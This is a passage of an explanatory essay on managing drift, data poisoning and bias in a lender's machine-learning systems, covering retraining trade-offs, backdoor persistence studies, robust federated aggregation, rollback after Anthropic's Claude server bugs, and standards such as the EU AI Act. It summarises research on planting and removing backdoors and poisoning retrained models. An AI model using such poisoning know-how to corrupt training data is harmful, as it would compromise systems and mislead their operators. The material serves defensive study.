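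A factor of exactly 12 suggests that the incomes are monthly instead of annual. The release log shows that an engineer updated the feature store overnight. Someone could have stolen her account, so the lender asks her whether she made the change. She confirms that she did, so the cause was a fault.

It also created a bias. Suppose the region has 60 per cent of the lender's minority applicants and 20 per cent of its majority applicants, and approval rates there fell by 25 percentage points for both groups. Across all regions, approval rates fell by 15 points for minority applicants and 5 points for majority applicants. After repairing the feature store, the lender has to rescore the affected applications.

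The second alarm is for a slow change, which would be classed as drift under the rule. Over 15 weeks, applications for large loans in another region have risen from 200 to 500 in every 1,000. The files and replays are normal, nobody has changed the software there, and no local event explains the rise. However, 270 of the 300 extra applications came through one loan broker, and many give the same few phone numbers.

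This could be innocent, since the broker may have run an advertising campaign and entered its own office numbers on the forms. To check, the lender finds independent contact details for 40 of the applicants and calls them, and 31 say they never applied. That is strong evidence of fraud, but it doesn't show whether the broker is responsible or someone has taken over its account.

Even if all 40 had confirmed their applications, the lender would not have known whether they meant to repay. It would have had to record the cause as undetermined and keep those loans out of its training data until the first repayments were due.

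## Controls that conflict, and who is responsible for them

A lender that keeps doubtful loans out of its training data protects its scoring model from poisoning. But if those loans are genuine and come from a new kind of borrower, the model learns about such borrowers late. Many defences against drift, bias and attack conflict in this way, and the people who run them often work in different teams or companies.

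### Retraining and poisoning

The NSA guidance tells operators to retrain regularly on the latest data because models go out of date. Each training run can also let in poisoned records, so the guidance recommends cleaning the data before every run, which requires someone to be able to tell poisoned records from genuine changes in the data.

Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied when this is possible for a model that learns from one dataset after another. They consider methods that limit how far each update moves the model. With a single parameter *w*, the new value is the one that minimises

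average loss on the new data + ½*h*(*w* − old value)²

where the operator chooses *h*. Suppose a weight stands at 1.0 and this week's loans alone would move it to 2.0. If the loss is ½(*w* − 2)², the new weight is (2 + *h*)/(1 + *h*), which is 1.5 for *h* = 1 and 1.1 for *h* = 9. A high *h* resists poison, but it resists the effects of a real rise in interest rates just as much.

| Attack | Can the operator guarantee that the model approaches the best one? |
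|---|---|
| Poisons a few datasets, by any amount | Yes |
| Keeps poisoning a share of all datasets with limited noise that averages out | Yes |
| Keeps poisoning a share of all datasets with unlimited noise | No |
| Keeps poisoning a share of all datasets and shifts their pattern | No |

The last result holds because a persistent, deliberate shift can be statistically indistinguishable from a real one. It applies to this family of methods and to an attacker who knows the model and the data. The lender can also use evidence from outside the data, such as phone calls to applicants, which the theorem does not cover.

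Retraining can also remove the effects of poisoned data. In *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) planted backdoors in image classifiers by poisoning 10 per cent of the data in one round of training. They then updated the classifiers on clean images that gradually rotated or changed colour. The updates maintained accuracy, which without them fell from 99 to 46 per cent over 15 rounds on rotating digits. The backdoors gradually stopped working, though they lasted longer if the attacker kept poisoning the data. But each update used only new data. If the lender trains each week's model on all its stored records, every new model will learn the backdoor again until someone deletes the poisoned records.

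The guidance also suggests adding clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned samples when there are few of them. This is doubtful as a defence against backdoors, because Souly and colleagues found that a hundred times more clean examples made hardly any difference.

The conflict is especially strong in malware detection, where programs change constantly and anyone can submit a sample. Yang and colleagues showed how attackers can get their own samples chosen for retraining. *ADAPT* (2025) presents a detector that retrains on its own predicted labels, but leaves defence against targeted poisoning as an open problem. According to *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026), the best detector of this kind when labels are scarce was designed without considering attackers. One alternative is to retrain only after a drift alarm, which *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining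 of Malware Classification Models* (2026) compares with retraining on a fixed schedule. Fewer training runs give attackers fewer chances to insert samples, but an attacker who can set off the alarm can choose when the next run happens.

Another approach is to limit how much any one period can affect a decision. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) proposed training a separate model on each short stretch of data and letting the most recent models vote. Suppose the lender uses its latest 11 models, each trained on two consecutive months, and they vote eight to three to reject an application. Each month's data reaches two models, so an attack that lasts one month can change at most two votes, and the lender still rejects the application, six to five. This holds however many false loans the attacker adds that month, as long as they cannot be backdated. A two-month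 attack can change three votes and reverse the decision.

This protection makes the lender's models slower to adapt. If interest rates jump, it takes seven months before six of the 11 models have been trained only on data from the new conditions.

### Unusual data from honest people

The NSA guidance recommends using representative data and removing suspicious outliers before training, but removing outliers can make the data less representative. Suppose 1,000 of the lender's 10,000 past loans belong to the minority. If the lender deletes the 100 most unusual loans and 40 of them belong to the minority, the minority loses 4 per cent of its records and the majority about 0.7 per cent.

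In federated learning, robust aggregation carries the same risk. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, tested eight aggregation rules on real medical data divided among four to six hospitals or regions. With no attacker present, he measured each member's influence on the shared model, where 1 means an equal share. These are the members that the median discounted most:

| Data | Member discounted most | Share of all records | Influence |
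|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | Switzerland | 6% | 0.49 |
| Breast cancer | Southern United States | 18% | 0.64 |
| Skin lesions | The largest centre | 53% | 0.48 |

The rule discounted members whose updates were far from the rest, and the heart data was the only dataset in which that was the smallest member. Compared with a plain average, the median raised accuracy at the worst-served heart hospital from 66.6 to 69.8 per cent, but lowered it at the worst-served skin centre from 43.8 to 37.1 per cent.

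One attack did more harm when the median was used as a defence than when updates were simply averaged. The attacker kept each parameter of its update one standard deviation from the honest average, so that no value looked extreme. On the heart data, the worst-served honest hospital lost 0.3 percentage points under the plain average and 9.5 under the median.

Giving larger members more weight can make matters worse. In a weighted median, a member with more than half the weight always determines the result. The largest skin centre therefore controlled the model completely, and accuracy at the second-largest was 43.1 per cent, compared with 74.3 per cent under a weighted average. Malkani recommends leaving weights out of the filtering step and checking results for each hospital. Because his models were simple and his groups were institutions, his figures are weak evidence of how large the effect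 would be for groups of borrowers.

*BOBA* (2022) found that models trained with the median or Krum can also fail completely on some categories when parties hold different mixtures of them. An attacker who wants to create bias may still pass the filter. *Fairis* (2026) explains that such an attacker keeps the model's accuracy close to normal, so the malicious update looks ordinary. Its method weights updates by a fairness score instead of by distance.

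The lender and its four partners should therefore use the aggregation rule to flag an unusual update for review, not to decide whether to reject it. They can test the update on verified loans to the kind of customers served by the partner that sent it. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) warns that reward schemes may punish honest participants who don't conform, and a fraud consortium would do this if it expelled partners whose updates were repeatedly rejected.

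### Adversarial training and difficult classes

Adversarial training protects against altered inputs, but it can increase errors more for some classes than for others. In tests on small photographs, *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) found that adversarial training increased errors on dogs and cats much more than on cars and ships. The animals were already harder to tell apart, and they also gained less protection from attack. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) also found wider gaps between classes. Giving more weight to the weak classes narrowed the gaps but lowered overall accuracy or robustness.

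Later methods may reduce that drawback. *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) reports accuracy on the worst class 5 to 10 per cent better than other methods. All three papers compare categories of image, so they don't show what would happen to groups of loan applicants. But they give the lender a reason to check accuracy for each group before adopting a hardened model, especially if software like the Kubeflow defence retrains the model automatically and measures only average accuracy.

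### Private logs and shared caches

Anthropic's privacy controls slowed its diagnosis of the three bugs in Claude's servers. The controls limited engineers' access to user conversations, particularly those that users had not sent in as feedback. Those conversations held examples that the engineers needed to reproduce the faults. Anthropic kept the controls and promised better tools for investigating problems that users report. It also added a release test that looks for unexpected characters and doesn't require access to private conversations.

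The lender can similarly record the model version, replica and region for every answer but leave out the customer's words, which would still let it match complaints to a faulty server. Checks for bias are harder, because the lender cannot compare ethnic groups without some information about ethnicity, and storing that information makes a break-in more damaging. Where the law allows it, a small, separate audit file that the scoring team cannot open is a reasonable compromise.

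Shared caches involve a similar trade-off between privacy and computing costs, which the lender can usually settle by sharing only its standard instructions.

### From a new model to full release

Most of these conflicts have no permanent solution, so the lender has to settle them each time it releases a model. It can start with a set of verified past loans, stored where the weekly pipeline cannot change them. If a new model does better on recent loans but much worse on these, someone should find out why before releasing it. The lender also needs to add newer loans to the set occasionally, because old loans can't show whether the model has learned a new pattern correctly.

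For the next check, the lender runs the old and new models on the same past applications and blocks the release if approvals of good borrowers in any group fall by more than, say, two percentage points. It should do this before a staged release, in which one replica gets the new model first. A small first stage limits the damage from a bad model, but it also hides harm to small groups. If the lender receives 2,700 applications a week, one of its 12 replicas handles about 225, perhaps 23 of them from the minority. With a true approval rate of 75 per cent, the observed rate for 23 people varies by about nine points from chance alone.

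Staged release catches crashes and gross errors, but it is not enough by itself. Anthropic tried changes on small groups of users and still missed its three bugs. The company then relied on **rollback**, a return to the previous version. It rolled back the faulty token-selection code for Claude Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although its engineers could not reproduce the bug in that model.

Rollback conflicts with the rule that replicas should refuse old models. That rule stops an attacker from reinstalling a model with a known weakness. To permit rollback, the lender can have replicas accept only the current version and one approved predecessor. After a rollback, it also has to rescore the people the bad model rejected, because restoring the earlier model doesn't change those decisions.

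### The lender, its cloud provider and its model provider

The lender rents machines from a cloud provider and sends overflow questions to an outside model provider. Contracts differ, but some duties follow from who has access. The cloud provider maintains the hardware, the model provider trains its model and decides when to change it, and the lender controls its own containers, keys, data and loan decisions. Tasks tend to be missed when one company has the control needed to do them and another has the knowledge.

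| Task | What the provider has | What the lender has |
|---|---|---|
| Close an exposed GPU monitor | A view of the rented machines from outside | Knowledge of what its staff installed |
| Turn on error correction in GPU memory | The setting | Knowledge of how sensitive its work is |
| Notice that a model has changed | The date and nature of the change | Knowledge of which answers have got worse |
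| Check a compressed model for bias | Knowledge that it compressed the model | Information about its customers |
| Separate customers' cached text | The cache | Knowledge of which customer sent each question |

A platform that resells a model adds another company between the developer and the customer. Anthropic rolled out the fix for its routing error to its own interface and Google's platform by 16 September 2025, and to Amazon's by 18 September. A lender using Claude through Amazon could not install the fix itself or easily find out whether its requests were still going to the wrong servers.

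The NSA guidance divides responsibility for data more explicitly. Curators should publish hashes, recheck their sources and certify that a dataset contains no malicious material as far as they know. Model developers should certify that their training data contained no known compromised data and, ideally, provide test results for their filters. Users should ask for these certificates and review the claims, and they remain responsible for the data they use. Because developers certify only that they know of no compromised data, they can honestly certify a model that has an undiscovered backdoor.

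The lender should therefore name one person responsible for each task in the table, even when a provider has to do the work. Its contracts should require providers to give notice before they change a model and to name a contact who can say which version answered a particular question.

### Standards and law

Several voluntary instruments help organisations assign this work:

| Instrument | What it asks for or provides | Publication |
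|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Organisations govern, map, measure and manage the risks of AI | 2023 |
| NIST's security overlays | Selections from its general catalogue of security controls, adapted to particular uses of AI | Proposed in 2025 |
| NIST's cyber profile for AI | Cybersecurity goals for protecting AI, using it in defence and resisting attacks that use it | Preliminary draft in 2025 |
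| ISO/IEC 42001 | A management system with policies, risk assessments and audits, which outside auditors can certify | 2023 |
| The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix | A list of controls, with the kind of company responsible for each | 2025 |
| ETSI's baseline for AI security | Security principles for the whole life of an AI system, with duties for developers and operators | Technical specification in 2025, later a European standard |

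An ISO certificate shows that an organisation has a working process for managing AI risks, not that a particular model is fair or hard to attack. The AI Controls Matrix most directly addresses gaps in responsibility between companies, because it assigns controls to cloud providers, model providers and their customers.

The EU AI Act, which is binding, treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk but exempts those that detect financial fraud, so the strict rules apply to the lender's scoring model but not its fraud model. Because the lender built the scoring model and uses it under its own name, it has the duties of both a provider and a user.

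Article 10 requires data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and examined for possible bias. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. It covers poisoned data, poisoned components and adversarial examples, and requires developers of systems that keep learning to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. The lender has such a feedback loop, because it learns how a loan turned out only if its model approved the applicant. Article 15 therefore covers both attacks and one kind of bias, whether or not the system is distributed. Article 72 requires providers to monitor performance after release, which should reveal some drift.

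The EU has postponed these high-risk duties until December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and until August 2028 for AI in products already subject to its safety laws. The articles contain no numerical limits or rules for resolving conflicts. If a filter against poisoning removes too many of the minority's loans, the lender has to decide how to balance Articles 10 and 15 and be able to justify its decision.

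### What Koneru's programme would catch

Koneru proposes that an organisation first appoint responsible people from its AI, operations, security and legal teams. It would then match the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 to NIST's framework, apply them to each stage of an AI system's life, and measure the results. Better-established programmes add central monitoring, supply-chain controls and strict access controls.

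The first step would help with tasks that nobody owns, but he lists only the organisation's own teams. The gaps between the lender and its providers would therefore remain unless the lender added the providers to its chart. His inventory of AI assets could also reveal a forgotten copy of LiteLLM.

Koneru's order of controls is less convincing, because he calls access control "critical and foundational" yet puts it among the additions for mature organisations. Intruders have mainly taken keys and computing time, often through services that required no login. A small lender should close those services and restrict its keys before it spends weeks matching two frameworks.

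His suggested indicators include the time taken to detect drift, assessments of bias and measures of how problems get fixed. Detection time would be useful for a fault with a clear start, such as monthly incomes replacing annual ones. But it leaves out drift that nobody detects. If the lender finds five of ten changes after an average of three days and never finds the other five, it can still report three days. It can improve the figure by making its detectors more sensitive, but this produces more false alarms. The start date of slow poisoning may be unknown, and a backdoor may cause no measurable drift.

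The other indicators have similar gaps. A bias assessment can miss harm in one region if it pools results across regions, and a fast repair time may only mean that staff deleted a planted passage before the attacker added another. Central monitoring would help connect such events, but it also puts sensitive logs in one place, so a single break-in exposes more.

The lender could get better figures from drills. In a test copy of its system, it could change one region's incomes to monthly values, compress one replica and add a few false loans. Staff would know when each problem began, so they could report how many problems they found, how quickly they found them and how many false alarms there were.

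Koneru reports no results from an organisation that has followed his programme, so his article gives no evidence on whether it reduces incidents. A fair test would track organisations before and after they adopted such a framework and compare them with similar organisations that did not. Even then, incident counts could mislead, because better monitoring may increase the number recorded.
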